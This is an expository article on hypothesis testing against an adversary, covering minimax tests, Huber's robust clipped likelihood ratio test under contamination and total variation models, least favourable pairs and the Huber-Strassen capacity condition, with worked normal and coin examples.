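# Hypothesis testing against an adversary

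## What is the game, and who plays it?

In statistics, hypothesis testing means using data to decide which of two explanations is true. In the textbook version, the data come from a source with no stake in the answer. In hypothesis testing against an adversary, someone who wants the decision to be wrong can interfere with the data, within limits, and the theory studies how well one can still decide.

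In digital forensics, an analyst may have to decide whether a particular camera took a photograph. Small defects in a camera's sensor leave a faint pattern in its pictures, which normally lets the analyst tell. But whoever took the picture may have edited the file to remove the pattern while keeping the picture looking right. Barni and Tondi (2013), in *Binary Hypothesis Testing Game with Training Data*, list this case alongside spam filters, whose designers must account for senders who alter their messages, and biometric checks, where an impostor builds a fake template. The analyst is the player who runs the test, and the adversary is the player who manipulates the data. Many papers call them the defender and the attacker.

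Research on such problems easily turns into a loop in which one group publishes a detector, another finds a way past it, and someone patches it. Barni and Tondi give avoiding this loop as one reason to use game theory. If the game has a solution, the analyst can learn from it how well the best test performs against the best attack, regardless of which detector is currently in use.

### Two hypotheses and two errors

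The null hypothesis is usually that nothing unusual has happened. In the camera case, the null is that the photograph came from some other camera, and the alternative hypothesis is that it came from this one. The analyst can make two kinds of error. A false alarm, or type I error, is rejecting a true null, which here means attributing the photograph to the wrong camera. A missed detection, or type II error, is accepting a false null, which is what the person who wiped the file wants the analyst to do.

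A test is a rule that turns data into a decision, and the rule may involve chance. Mao's lecture notes *Hypothesis Testing* (2022) define a randomised test as a function that gives the probability of rejecting the null for each possible data set. Suppose the null is that a coin is fair, the alternative is that it favours heads, and the analyst has ten tosses and will tolerate false alarms 5% of the time. Rejecting on nine or more heads produces false alarms only 1.1% of the time, well below the limit, while rejecting on eight or more produces them 5.5% of the time, just above it. To reach exactly 5%, the analyst always rejects on nine or ten heads and rejects on exactly eight with probability 0.89. Few statisticians do this in practice, but randomisation matters much more when there is an opponent.

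Let P be the distribution of the data under the null and Q their distribution under the alternative. The likelihood ratio of an observation x is L(x) = Q(x)/P(x). A likelihood ratio test rejects the null when L(x) is above some threshold c, accepts it when L(x) is below c, and flips a biased coin when L(x) = c. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that among all tests whose false alarm probability is at most α, the likelihood ratio test whose false alarm probability is exactly α has the smallest probability of missed detection.

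This is because α limits the total probability of a false alarm. Rejecting on an outcome x adds P(x) to that probability and Q(x) to the probability of detection, so L(x) is the detection gained per unit of false alarm. The analyst should therefore reject on the outcomes with the highest L(x) first and stop when the false-alarm probability reaches α. Mao's proof uses much the same idea. It compares the likelihood ratio test with any rival whose false-alarm probability is at most α. Where Q(x) is greater than c·P(x), the likelihood ratio test always rejects, so it rejects at least as often as the rival; where Q(x) is smaller, it never rejects. So if we subtract the rival's rejection probability from the likelihood ratio test's and multiply the difference by Q(x) − c·P(x), the result is never negative. Summing over all x shows that the likelihood ratio test's detection probability exceeds the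 rival's by at least c times the amount by which the rival's false-alarm probability falls short of α, which cannot be less than zero.

We will often use a small example in which the analyst has one measurement, x, normally distributed with variance 1 and mean −1 under the null or +1 under the alternative. The likelihood ratio is e^(2x), which rises with x, so every likelihood ratio test is equivalent to a cut-off on x. With the cut-off at 0, a false alarm occurs when a normal variable is more than one standard deviation above its mean, which has probability 15.9%. By symmetry, a missed detection has the same probability. Raising the cut-off to 0.645 lowers the probability of a false alarm to 5% and raises that of a missed detection to 36%.

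### How far apart are two distributions?

No test can get both errors below about 16%. This limit follows from the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For any test without randomisation, the two errors add up to 1 minus the difference between the probability of rejecting under Q and the probability of rejecting under P. Rejection is a single event, so that difference is at most the total variation distance, and randomising does not raise the limit. The larger error is therefore at least half of 1 minus the distance. In the normal example the distance is 0.683, so the larger error is at least 15.9%. The cut-off at 0 achieves this bound, which makes it the minimax test, the one whose largest error is as small as possible. An adversary can raise the bound by bringing the two distributions closer together, and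 if they coincide, the analyst can do no better than guess.

With many independent observations the errors get small, and the useful question becomes how fast. An error probability has error exponent E if it is about 2^(−nE) after n observations. The natural unit here is the relative entropy, or Kullback-Leibler divergence:

D(P||Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ (P(x)/Q(x)),

with an integral in place of the sum for continuous data. It is the average number of bits of evidence for P over Q that one observation supplies when P is true. For the normal example it comes to 2/ln 2, or 2.89 bits. Swapping P and Q makes no difference there, but in general it does. Tell a fair coin from one that lands heads nine times in ten, and each toss yields on average 0.74 bits if the coin is fair and only 0.53 if it is biased, because tails are such a giveaway against the biased coin.

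Suppose the analyst caps the false alarm probability at any fixed level between 0 and 1 and then makes missed detections as rare as possible. By the Chernoff-Stein lemma, the probability of a missed detection shrinks with exponent D(P||Q). To achieve nearly this exponent, the analyst can accept the null whenever the data favour P by at least D(P||Q) − δ bits per observation, for a small δ. If the null is true, the law of large numbers brings the average number of bits per observation close to D(P||Q), so false alarms are rare with enough data. If the alternative is true, every sequence that leads to acceptance is at least 2^(n(D(P||Q) − δ)) times less probable under Q than under P. Since the probabilities under P cannot add up to more than 1, the chance of a missed detection is at most 2^(−n(D(P||Q) − δ)). No test has a better exponent than D(P||Q), because any test with a limited false alarm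 rate has to accept a non-vanishing share of the typical output of P, and those sequences are only about 2^(nD(P||Q)) times rarer under Q. *Adversarial hypothesis testing and a quantum Stein's Lemma for restricted measurements* (Brandão, Harrow and colleagues, 2013) builds on the same steps to deal with a hostile source.

Exponents describe the long run, and with little data they make a test look better than it is. Suppose the probability of a missed detection in the normal example must be less than one in a million, or about 2^-20. The exponent is 2.89 bits per observation, so the estimate from the lemma is 20/2.89, or about seven observations. But with false alarms at 5%, the exact probability of a missed detection after seven observations is about 1.3 in 10,000. It takes eleven observations to get below one in a million.

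### Moves, values and saddle points

The game has two players, an analyst who chooses a test and an adversary who chooses how to manipulate the data. It is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one player wins the other loses, so a single number, the payoff, describes the outcome for both. The payoff is some measure of error, which the adversary wants to make large and the analyst wants to make small. Barni and Tondi cap the false alarm probability and use the missed detection probability as the payoff. Others use the larger of the two error probabilities, or their sum.

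An analyst who commits first finds the highest error the adversary could cause for each test, then picks the test for which that error is lowest. An adversary who commits first picks the strategy that makes the analyst's lowest achievable error as high as possible. The resulting error is never higher than when the analyst commits first, because the analyst can respond to the adversary's choice. When the two errors are equal, that error is the value of the game. The two strategies that achieve it form a saddle point, which means neither player gains by changing strategy alone.

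The two numbers can differ, as a toy game shows. The adversary must leave a trace in one of two places, and the analyst has time to inspect only one. A player who sees the other's choice before choosing always wins, so the probability of detection is 1 if that player is the analyst and 0 if it is the adversary. If both choose at once, without randomizing, there is no saddle point, because in each of the four combinations one player would have done better by switching.

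Randomisation solves this problem. If the analyst inspects the left-hand place with probability p, an adversary who knows p, but not how the analyst's coin will land, hides wherever inspection is less likely. Detection then has probability p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller. The analyst does best with p = 1/2, which guarantees a detection probability of 1/2 whatever the adversary does. Likewise, an adversary who hides left or right with equal probability holds detection to 1/2 whatever the analyst does. The value of the game is therefore 1/2, and this pair of strategies is a saddle point. It no longer matters who announces a strategy first, provided the announcement covers only the odds, because a player who sees the outcome of the other's coin regains the full advantage of moving second.

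The order of moves is an important modelling choice. An oblivious adversary fixes a strategy before the data are generated, while an adaptive one chooses its strategy after seeing some or all of the data.

A saddle point of a zero-sum game is also a Nash equilibrium, the more general notion of a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing strategy alone. Barni and Tondi complain that the practical meaning of Nash equilibria is hard to grasp, because nothing guarantees that the players will reach one, especially when there are several. This is less of a problem in zero-sum games. An analyst who plays a saddle-point strategy gets at least the value of the game whatever the adversary does, and all saddle points have the same value.

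### Nature as the opponent, and a real one

Statisticians treated hypothesis testing as a game before they studied it with an actual adversary. Wald's *Statistical Decision Functions* (1949) applies theorems about zero-sum two-person games to statistical decisions in general. Hypothesis testing is a special case, and if the loss is 0 for a correct decision and 1 for a wrong one, the expected loss is the probability of error. Wald's example is a test of whether a normal mean is zero. Opinions differed on how much this work owed to John von Neumann's 1928 paper on games, according to a biographical article at the University of St Andrews. In Lyapunov's encyclopedia entry, *Statistical game*, the players are Nature, who chooses the random process behind the data, and the statistician, who chooses a decision rule. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over processes for Nature and a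 randomised rule for the statistician.

Wald proved that for a broad class of these games the two orders of play give the same value. This is useful because the calculation is often easier when Nature commits first. One finds the hardest case Nature could present, then works out the best rule for that case alone. For a test between two hypotheses, the hardest case is a least favourable pair, meaning the two distributions, one for each hypothesis, that are hardest to tell apart. The minimax test is then an ordinary likelihood ratio test built for that pair, as the survey *Minimax Robust Detection* (Fauß, Zoubir and Poor, 2021) explains, so running it takes no more computation than running a standard test.

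The statistician assumes that nature is an adversary only to play safe, as the web page *The Mighty Maximin and worst-case analysis* puts it. One may reasonably question whether this is the right way to deal with a world that is indifferent to the outcome. Milnor's *Games Against Nature* (1951) compared criteria for such games by the axioms they satisfy. Critics usually call minimax methods "too pessimistic". Fauß and colleagues think this criticism is sometimes fair and about as often based on misconceptions, and that a lot depends on the kind of uncertainty the analyst faces.

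The charge of pessimism is much weaker when the opponent is real, because someone who wants the test to fail and knows how it works will look for the worst case. Averaging over possible situations is sensible when the world is indifferent, but it is risky against a competent adversary, who will exploit weaknesses that carry little weight in the average. Wald's Nature needed only a list of possible processes, but with a real opponent the analyst also has to specify what the opponent can change and by how much, whether they know the test, and whether they see the data before acting. The opponent's interests may also not be exactly opposed to the analyst's. The minimax guarantee still holds in that case, because it covers everything the adversary can do, but it may be more cautious than necessary.

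### Four powers

The literature gives the adversary one of four powers, and most of the differences between its results come from which one it is.

The mildest adversary only chooses a distribution for each hypothesis, and the data are then drawn from it at random. The choice must come from the hypothesis's uncertainty set, which contains all the distributions that the adversary may substitute for the nominal one. In the normal example, if the mean can be anything up to −1 under the null and anything from +1 upwards under the alternative, the cut-off at 0 still has errors of at most 15.9%. The adversary does the most harm by picking −1 and +1. The cut-off and these two means form a saddle point, and the freedom to pick other means doesn't help the adversary. Brandão and colleagues give a similar example with coins, where telling a heads probability of at most 1/3 from one of at least 2/3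 is no harder than telling 1/3 from 2/3.

In their other example, the coin is fair under one hypothesis, and under the other the adversary picks a coin with heads probability 1/3 or 2/3 for every toss. If the adversary picks between the two with equal probability each time, the tosses are indistinguishable from those of a fair coin, and no amount of data helps. If the adversary had to use the same coin throughout, the analyst could tell the hypotheses apart by counting heads. So it matters whether the adversary chooses once or again for each observation. When the adversary chooses each time, the analyst has to consider mixtures of the permitted distributions, even if the set doesn't list them. *A doubly composite Chernoff-Stein lemma and its applications* (Lami, 2025) defines both errors as worst cases over such sets and extends the lemma, under fairly loose conditions, to sets of distributions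 under which the observations may depend on one another.

An adversary may instead corrupt a fraction ε of the data, called the contamination level. In the weaker version of this model, each observation has probability ε of coming from a distribution the adversary chooses, so the model is a particular kind of uncertainty set. In the stronger version, the adversary sees the whole sample and then replaces up to a fraction ε of it. In both versions, a single corrupted value can overwhelm the ordinary likelihood ratio test. In the normal example, a measurement x carries 2.89x bits of evidence for the alternative, so one planted value of −1000 cancels, on average, a thousand uncorrupted measurements. Peter Huber proposed clipping the ratio in 1965, and Fauß and colleagues date robust detection as a subject from that work.

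The person who wiped the camera's traces had yet another power, editing existing data. This adversary starts from a real sequence or input and may change all of it slightly, limited only by a budget. For a sequence, the limit is the distortion budget Δ, the maximum average change per symbol; for a single input, it is the perturbation radius r, the largest distance the adversary may move it. Barni and Tondi study the sequence version, which grew out of the problem of identifying an image's source. The single-input version includes adversarial inputs to trained classifiers, such as a picture altered very slightly so that the software mislabels it. An editor sees the data before acting, which was the winning position in the toy game.

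Finally, the adversary may choose each new distribution after seeing all the earlier observations. Brandão and colleagues analyse this model, in which the sets of permitted distributions stay the same from round to round but the choice within them can depend on past observations in any way. For example, an intruder on a network might watch the traffic so far and adjust the next burst accordingly. Such an adversary knows more than one who fixes everything in advance but less than an editor, because the adversary still can't control the outcome of the next random draw.

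## Which test is best when part of the data may be false?

The best-understood adversary can replace a small share of the observations with any values. Huber (1965), in *A Robust Version of the Probability Ratio Test*, solved the game against this adversary exactly. He wanted a test in which a few bad observations could not outweigh all the others.

The ordinary likelihood ratio test fails this requirement because it adds up the observations' log likelihood ratios, with no limit on the size of any one term. In the normal example, a reading x adds 2x in natural logarithms, so one false reading of 50 adds 100, and about fifty honest readings under the null are needed to cancel it.

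Suppose the analyst takes 20 readings and rejects the null when the total is positive. When every reading is genuine, this test gives a false alarm about four times in a million. If each reading instead has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that at least one of the 20 is false is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. An adversary can raise the false alarm rate to that level by making every false reading enormous.

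In Huber's contamination model, the uncertainty set for the null contains every distribution of the form

P′ = (1 − ε)P + εH,

where H can be anything. The set for the alternative has the same form, with Q in place of P, and the adversary may choose a different H for it. The analyst knows P, Q and ε but doesn't know H or which readings are false. Another way to describe the set is that P′(x) is at least (1 − ε)P(x) for every x. The adversary can add probability wherever it does most harm, but can't selectively remove the honest readings that are inconvenient.

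### Finding the hardest pair

The minimax test is the likelihood ratio test for the least favourable pair of distributions, P* and Q*, so the task is to find that pair.

Under the null, the adversary has a total probability of ε to place and wants to cause false alarms, so it should add probability where the likelihood ratio L(x) = Q(x)/P(x) is high. It should spread this probability over several values, because a single value that received all of it would become common under the null, and an analyst who knew this would stop treating that value as evidence for the alternative. The adversary therefore adds probability first where the ratio is highest, until the ratio there falls to the level of the next highest values, then adds to all of those together, and so on until the ε runs out. The ratio then has the same value, b, everywhere the adversary has added probability.

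Under the alternative the adversary wants missed detections, and so adds probability where L(x) is low, raising the ratio there to a common level a. At high values of L(x) nothing is added under the alternative, so Q*(x) is just (1 − ε)Q(x), and for the ratio to equal b, P*(x) must be (1 − ε)Q(x)/b. The same reasoning at the low end completes the pair:

P*(x) = (1 − ε)P(x) where L(x) < b, and (1 − ε)Q(x)/b where L(x) ≥ b;

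Q*(x) = (1 − ε)Q(x) where L(x) > a, and (1 − ε)a·P(x) where L(x) ≤ a.

The added probability must come to exactly ε under each hypothesis, which fixes the two levels:

(1 − ε) Σ (Q(x)/b − P(x)) = ε, summing over all x with L(x) > b;

(1 − ε) Σ (a·P(x) − Q(x)) = ε, summing over all x with L(x) < a.

For continuous data, integrals replace the sums. The left side of the first equation equals (1 − ε) times the total variation distance between P and Q at b = 1, and falls towards zero as b grows. If ε is smaller than the value at b = 1, the first equation has exactly one solution above 1 and the second has exactly one solution below 1.

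The test uses the ratio of Q* to P*. The factor 1 − ε cancels, so the ratio equals L(x) when L(x) is between a and b, a when L(x) is below a, and b when L(x) is above b. The analyst runs an ordinary likelihood ratio test, except that no single observation can contribute a factor smaller than a or larger than b. If ε differs between the two hypotheses, the ratio is also multiplied by a constant.

All of this assumes that the analyst knows P and Q exactly. *Robust Hypothesis Testing with Wasserstein Uncertainty Sets* (2021) describes the case where the analyst has only a sample from each hypothesis and uses the raw samples as P and Q. Any value that occurs in only one sample then gets a ratio of zero or infinity, and Huber's pair no longer leads to a meaningful test.

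### Why no other choice does more harm

The derivation so far gives only a plausible account of what a clever adversary would do. To prove that the result is a saddle point, we have to show that no other pair in the two sets gives the clipped test a larger error of either kind.

Write s(x) for the clipped ratio and take any threshold λ that is at least a and less than b. Then s(x) ≤ λ exactly when L(x) ≤ λ. For all such x, P*(x) equals (1 − ε)P(x), which is the least probability that any null in the set can give to x. So s(x) ≤ λ is at least as probable under every other permitted null as under P*, and s(x) > λ is at most as probable:

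P′(s(x) > λ) ≤ P*(s(x) > λ).

For any other λ the two sides are equal, because s(x) is always in the range from a to b. Statisticians call this relation stochastic dominance. A symmetric argument shows that s(x) ≤ λ is at least as probable under Q* as under any other permitted alternative.

With one observation, this proves the adversary's half of the saddle point, because P* makes false alarms as frequent as possible, and Q* missed detections, whatever threshold the analyst uses. The analyst's half follows from the Neyman-Pearson result. The clipped test is the likelihood ratio test for P* against Q*, so no other test does better against that pair.

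A standard device called a coupling extends the argument from one observation to many. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog, 2026) uses a coupling against a related adversary who can only delete data. For each of n observations, we draw a fresh random percentile and look up the value of log s(x) at that percentile under both P′ and P*. Because of dominance, the P′ value never exceeds the P* value. The same is then true of their sums, so for every n, the sum passes any given threshold at least as often under P*. *From Asymptotic to Finite-Sample Minimax Robust Hypothesis Testing* (Gül, 2026) states more generally that a pair with this dominance property for one observation is least favourable for any number of them.

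The coupling does not require P′ to be the same each time, so the adversary may switch distributions between observations or let each choice depend on earlier readings. As long as the distribution of each reading, given the past, stays within the set, that reading's clipped ratio is still no larger than the one at the same percentile of P*, and the draws from P* are independent. The adversary therefore does no better with correlated or shifting contamination than with independent draws from the least favourable pair. Fauß and colleagues stress that this is a property of the solution and need not be assumed at the outset.

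Dominance also helps with setting the threshold. For a fixed number of observations, the analyst can calculate the false alarm rate under P*, and no permitted null has a higher one. Huber also treated tests that stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough, but Saha and Ramdas (2024) point out in *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives* that he gave no recipe for reaching a chosen false alarm rate with them. One recipe relies on the average of s(x), which is exactly 1 under P* and therefore, by dominance, at most 1 under any permitted null. By Ville's inequality (1939), a running product of such non-negative factors has a probability of at most α of ever reaching 1/α. The analyst can therefore keep multiplying clipped ratios and reject if the product reaches 1/α.

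### The normal example with 5% contamination

In the normal example the ratio rises with x, so clipping the ratio at b amounts to clipping the reading at some t with b = e^(2t). By symmetry the lower level is a = e^(−2t). Let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z. Under the alternative a reading exceeds t with probability Φ(1 − t), and under the null with probability 1 − Φ(1 + t), so the equation for b becomes

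Φ(1 + t) + e^(−2t)·Φ(1 − t) = 1/(1 − ε).

For ε = 0.05 the right side is 1.0526. At t = 0.947 the left side is 0.9742 + 0.1504 × 0.5211, which is also 1.0526. The logarithm of the ratio is therefore clipped at ±1.89, so readings of 0.95 and 50 both change the odds by a factor of 6.65, the most that any single reading can change them in either direction.

This clipping is severe, since about 55% of honest readings fall outside the range from −0.947 to 0.947 and lose some of their weight. Yet the test loses little accuracy when all the data are honest. With 20 honest readings, its false alarm rate is about 12 in a million, compared with 4 in a million for the ordinary test. Under the worst 5% contamination, its rate rises to about 1 in 2,000, while the ordinary test's rises to 64%.

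Under the null, the worst-case false readings, those that P* adds, resemble slightly high readings from the alternative, so most people wouldn't call them outliers. They average about 2, and 94% of them lie between 0.95 and 3. Fauß and colleagues find the same pattern in their own example and conclude that data can look clean and still be close to the worst case, for instance when a faulty sensor drifts around a plausible wrong value. False readings at 50 would harm the clipped test just as much, since it treats everything above 0.947 alike, but an analyst who suspected them could ignore readings near 50. So the adversary needs false readings that remain harmful even when the analyst knows their distribution.

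With very few observations, the analyst also has to randomise. Suppose there is one reading and the false alarm limit is 5%. The adversary can put all the false readings at values where the analyst rejects the null hypothesis, and these alone bring the false alarm rate to 5%. Without randomisation, the analyst can stay within the limit only by never rejecting. When the reading is above 0.947, the minimax test rejects with probability 0.67. Such readings have probability 7.4% under P*, so the false alarm rate is exactly 5%, and the test still detects a true alternative a third of the time in the worst case.

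As ε grows, the clipping gets tighter, until at t = 0 the clipped ratio is always 1. The equation then becomes 2Φ(1) = 1/(1 − ε). Since Φ(1) is 0.8413, ε is 1 − 1/1.6827, or 0.406. At this level the two uncertainty sets meet, and the adversary can make the data look the same under both hypotheses, so no test works, however much data there is. For a general pair of hypotheses at total variation distance d, the sets meet at ε = d/(1 + d), which never exceeds one half and is lower when the hypotheses are closer together. The distributions in Fauß and colleagues' example become indistinguishable when ε is about 28%.

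Just below the meeting point, the clipping is so tight that only the sign of each reading matters, and the test becomes a majority vote. A vote also works at lower levels of contamination, though not as well as Huber's test. With 20 readings and ε = 0.05, its worst-case error is about 1 in 600. However, the analyst can use a vote without knowing ε. Huber's test requires ε, which *A General Decision Theory for Huber's ε-Contamination Model* (2015) treats as a serious weakness, since nobody can estimate ε when the contamination may have any distribution. That paper proposes a test that, like the vote, adds up indicator functions, each worth 0 or 1, instead of multiplying likelihood ratios.

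### When the adversary can choose which readings to change

In the contamination model, the false readings are chosen at random. Huber also solved a version in which the uncertainty set contains every distribution within total variation distance ε of the nominal one. In this version, the adversary can look at each reading before deciding whether to change it, as long as the overall probability of a change is at most ε.

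Suppose a coin is fair under the null and lands heads with probability 0.9 under the alternative, with ε = 0.05. In the contamination model, the adversary replaces tosses chosen at random. Replacing them all with heads raises the probability of heads under the null only to 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.525, because half of the replaced tosses were already heads. In the total variation model, the adversary chooses which tosses to change, so it can change only tails and raise the probability to 0.55. Under the alternative, the adversary can lower the probability of heads to 0.855 in the contamination model and 0.85 in the total variation model.

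The least favourable pair again leads to a clipped likelihood ratio, but the formulas differ. Where L(x) lies between a and b, the adversary leaves both distributions as they are. Where L(x) is greater than b,

P*(x) = (P(x) + Q(x))/(1 + b) and Q*(x) = b·(P(x) + Q(x))/(1 + b),

and where L(x) is less than a, the same formulas hold with a in place of b. Under the null, the adversary takes probability ε away from the readings that point most strongly to the null and moves it to those that point most strongly to the alternative. The equations for the clipping levels are

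Σ (Q(x) − b·P(x)) = ε(1 + b), summing over all x with L(x) > b;

Σ (a·P(x) − Q(x)) = ε(1 + a), summing over all x with L(x) < a.

The dominance proof needs only one change. For thresholds between a and b, the lowest probability of L(x) ≤ λ under any permitted null is now P(L(x) ≤ λ) − ε, and P* attains it.

In the normal example with ε = 0.05, the best test clips the logarithm of the ratio at ±1.83 under the total variation model and at ±1.89 under the contamination model. The difference between the two models grows with ε. The total variation sets around P and Q meet when ε is half the distance between P and Q, because the even mixture of P and Q then belongs to both sets. In the normal example, they meet at ε = 0.34, compared with 0.41 for the contamination sets.

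Gül extends the total variation solution to sets of unequal size. He also states that a and b must multiply to 1 when the sizes are equal, but this also requires P and Q to be mirror images of each other, as they are in the normal example. For the coin, b is 0.85/0.55, or 1.55, and a is 0.15/0.45, or 0.33, so their product is 0.52.

### The most similar pair by every measure

Another way to look for a least favourable pair is to ask which two permitted distributions are most alike. The answer could depend on how one measures likeness. A large family of measures, the f-divergences, has the form

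Σ P(x)·f(Q(x)/P(x)),

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Taking f(u) = |u − 1|/2 gives the total variation distance, and f(u) = −log₂ u gives the relative entropy D(P||Q). For many uncertainty sets, different choices of f pick out different pairs. Huber's pair minimises all of them at once.

Suppose a false alarm counts c times as much as a missed detection. The lowest weighted error any test can achieve is Σ min(c·P(x), Q(x)), because for each x the analyst takes whichever decision adds less to the sum. If c lies between a and b, the test that rejects when L(x) > c is the best test for P* and Q*, and by dominance its weighted error is no higher against any other permitted pair. The best test for that other pair has a weighted error at least as low. So P* and Q* make the lowest achievable weighted error as high as possible. When c is outside the range from a to b, the check is trivial.

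Costs are linked to divergences because any smooth convex function is a straight line plus a weighted sum of hinges, with no negative weights. A hinge is a function that is zero up to some point c and then rises at a constant slope. The straight line contributes the same amount for every pair, and a hinge at c contributes 1 − Σ min(c·P(x), Q(x)), which is smallest when the lowest achievable cost is highest. A pair that maximises the cost for every c therefore minimises every f-divergence with a smooth f. Peter Huber and Volker Strassen showed in 1973 that the converse also holds, as part of their general theory of when least favourable pairs exist.

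Huber's pair minimises relative entropy, among other quantities, so it also gives the lowest error exponent of any permitted pair. In the normal example, 5% contamination cuts the exponent from 2.89 bits per observation to 1.46.

That figure is for the worst case, but even when the adversary does nothing, the clipped ratio supplies an average of only 1.68 bits of evidence per reading under the alternative. *Beyond least-favorable distribution pairs* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) shows how to recover much of this kind of loss in one setting. The null is a total variation set around a known distribution with finitely many outcomes, and the alternative is everything outside that set. Before each observation, the analyst estimates the actual distribution from the earlier data, then clips the ratio of that estimate to the known distribution. The analyst multiplies the clipped ratios together and rejects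 the null once the product reaches 1/α. For very small α, the average number of observations needed is close to log₂(1/α) divided by the relative entropy between the actual distribution and the nearest permitted null. No test with the same false alarm limit can improve on that, even if its designer knows the actual distribution. The procedure stops only to reject, so it never formally accepts the null, and it needs more observations to learn the distribution when there are more possible outcomes.

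### The same remedy in estimation

In 1964 Huber studied how to estimate the centre of a normal distribution when some of the data are contaminated. His 1965 paper grew out of the question of how to test hypotheses about that centre. His estimators, called M-estimators, also work by clipping. The ordinary mean is the value θ at which the deviations xᵢ − θ add up to zero. Huber's estimate is the value at which they add up to zero after each is clipped to the range from −k to k. A very large k gives the mean, and as k shrinks towards zero the estimate approaches the median.

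In the normal example, rejecting when the sum of the clipped log likelihood ratios is positive is equivalent to estimating the centre and checking which of the two means is closer. Clipping the log likelihood ratio at ±1.89 is the same as clipping x at ±0.947, and the clipped readings have a positive sum exactly when the M-estimate with k = 0.947 is above zero. A false alarm happens when the true centre is −1 and the estimate overshoots it by more than 1, so the worst-case error of 1 in 2,000 for 20 readings is also the worst-case probability of overshooting by that much. Huber used this connection in 1968 to find estimators that are optimal for a given sample size. *Computation of Finite Sample Risks of M-Estimators on Neighborhoods* (Ruckdeschel and Kohl, 2018) compares ways of calculating such probabilities for both the contamination and the total variation model.

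The best k depends on what the analyst wants from the estimate. In 1964 Huber minimised the largest variance in large samples, assuming symmetric contamination. For ε = 0.05 this gives k = 1.40, which is much looser than 0.947. But a real adversary has no reason to contaminate the data symmetrically, and one-sided contamination biases the estimate as well as increasing its variance. In *Optimal Robust M-Estimates of Location*, Fraiman, Yohai and Zamar allow for this by minimising combinations of variance and bias.

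Robust testing differs from robust estimation in how it treats outliers and in what determines the breakdown point, the amount of contamination that makes a method useless. Some robust estimators give very distant readings no weight, whereas Huber's test always counts a reading of 50 as the strongest evidence for the alternative that one observation can provide. In estimation, the breakdown point depends on the estimator. For the median it is 50%, since an adversary who controls less than half the data can't move it arbitrarily far. In testing, as Fauß and colleagues explain, it depends on the hypotheses, because an adversary need only move the data far enough to make one hypothesis look like the other. In the normal example that distance is 1, from either mean to the midpoint, and 40.6% contamination is just enough to shift the median of a large sample by that much.

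## When does a worst-case pair of distributions exist?

Huber's least favourable pair causes the most errors at every threshold and for any number of observations. *Old Bands, New Tracks* (2015) points out that dominance at every threshold is sufficient but not necessary for a test with one observation and a fixed threshold, and that a pair that is worst at one particular threshold exists under much milder conditions. With many observations, however, the analyst adds up log likelihood ratios, and the distribution of the total depends on the whole distribution of each term, so a pair that is worst at only one threshold is no longer guaranteed to be the worst.

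*Robust Multi-Hypothesis Testing with Moment-Constrained Uncertainty Sets* (Magesh, Sun and colleagues, 2022) gives a small case in which no pair is worst at every threshold. An observation is 0, 1 or 2. The null distribution is fixed, with probabilities of 0.45, 0.25 and 0.30 for these values, so its mean is 0.85. Under the alternative, the adversary may choose any distribution on these values with a mean of at least 0.9.

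Every candidate for a worst-case pair can be ruled out case by case, but comparing two thresholds is enough to show that none exists here. If both errors count equally, the hardest alternative is the one closest to the null in total variation distance. The adversary can raise the mean by 0.05 while moving the least probability by shifting 0.025 from 0 to 2, which gives probabilities of 0.425, 0.25 and 0.325 for 0, 1 and 2. If a false alarm instead counts 1.06 times as much as a missed detection, the analyst can reduce the weighted error against that alternative to 0.993 by rejecting only on a 2. Against the alternative 0.417, 0.265 and 0.318, whose likelihood ratio never exceeds 1.06, the analyst can do no better than always accept the null, for a weighted error of 1. Moving probability only to 2 changes the null least, but it makes a 2 stronger evidence for the alternative. When the analyst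 demands stronger evidence, the adversary does better by spreading the added probability over 1 and 2, so the adversary has to know the threshold to choose the hardest alternative.

### The condition of Huber and Strassen

*Minimax Tests and the Neyman-Pearson Lemma for Capacities* (Huber and Strassen, 1973) gives a general condition under which the same pair of distributions is worst for every test threshold, so the adversary does not need to know the threshold. The condition is on v(A), the highest probability that any distribution in the uncertainty set gives to the event A. In the contamination model, v(A) = (1 − ε)P(A) + ε for every event except the empty one. In the total variation model, v(A) is the smaller of P(A) + ε and 1. Buja treats a set that combines the two models. For an adversary who can only delete data, Vallinayagam and colleagues use (1 + ε)P(A), also capped at 1.

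Such a function is a capacity if it is 0 for the empty event and 1 for the whole space, never falls when the event grows, and meets some continuity conditions that matter only when there are infinitely many outcomes. A capacity is 2-alternating if, for all events A and B,

v(A ∪ B) + v(A ∩ B) ≤ v(A) + v(B),

where A ∪ B means that at least one of the events happens and A ∩ B that both do. In other words, adding some outcomes to a large event raises v by no more than adding the same outcomes to a smaller event inside it.

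For each hypothesis, the theorem requires the capacity v to be 2-alternating and the uncertainty set to contain every distribution that gives each event A a probability of at most v(A). A least favourable pair then exists, and the minimax test is the likelihood ratio test for that pair.

Suppose there are three outcomes, 0, 1 and 2, with nominal probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and contamination of ε = 0.1. Then v is 0.55 for {0}, 0.37 for {1}, 0.28 for {2}, 0.82 for {0, 1}, 0.73 for {0, 2} and 0.55 for {1, 2}. For the separate events {0} and {1}, the left side of the condition is 0.82 and the right side is 0.92. For the overlapping events {0, 1} and {1, 2}, both sides are 1.37. In any contamination model, the two sides are equal when the events overlap, and the right side is larger by ε when they do not.

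The 2-alternating property matters because the events "the ratio is above λ" are nested, and dominance requires a single null distribution to give each of them its highest permitted probability. Suppose these events are {2}, {1, 2} and the whole space, with limits of 0.28, 0.55 and 1. The null must then give outcome 2 a probability of 0.28, outcome 1 a probability of 0.27 and outcome 0 a probability of 0.45. The 2-alternating property ensures that a distribution built this way never exceeds the limit on any other event. The two distributions must still be found together, since their own ratio determines which events are nested, and Huber and Strassen's theorem proves that this is possible.

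The example with a mean of at least 0.9 fails the second requirement. In that example, v is 2-alternating, with value 0.55 for {0} and 1 for every other non-empty event. But a distribution that reaches the limit on both {0} and {0, 1} gives the outcomes 0, 1 and 2 probabilities 0.55, 0.45 and 0. Its mean is 0.45, so it is not in the set.

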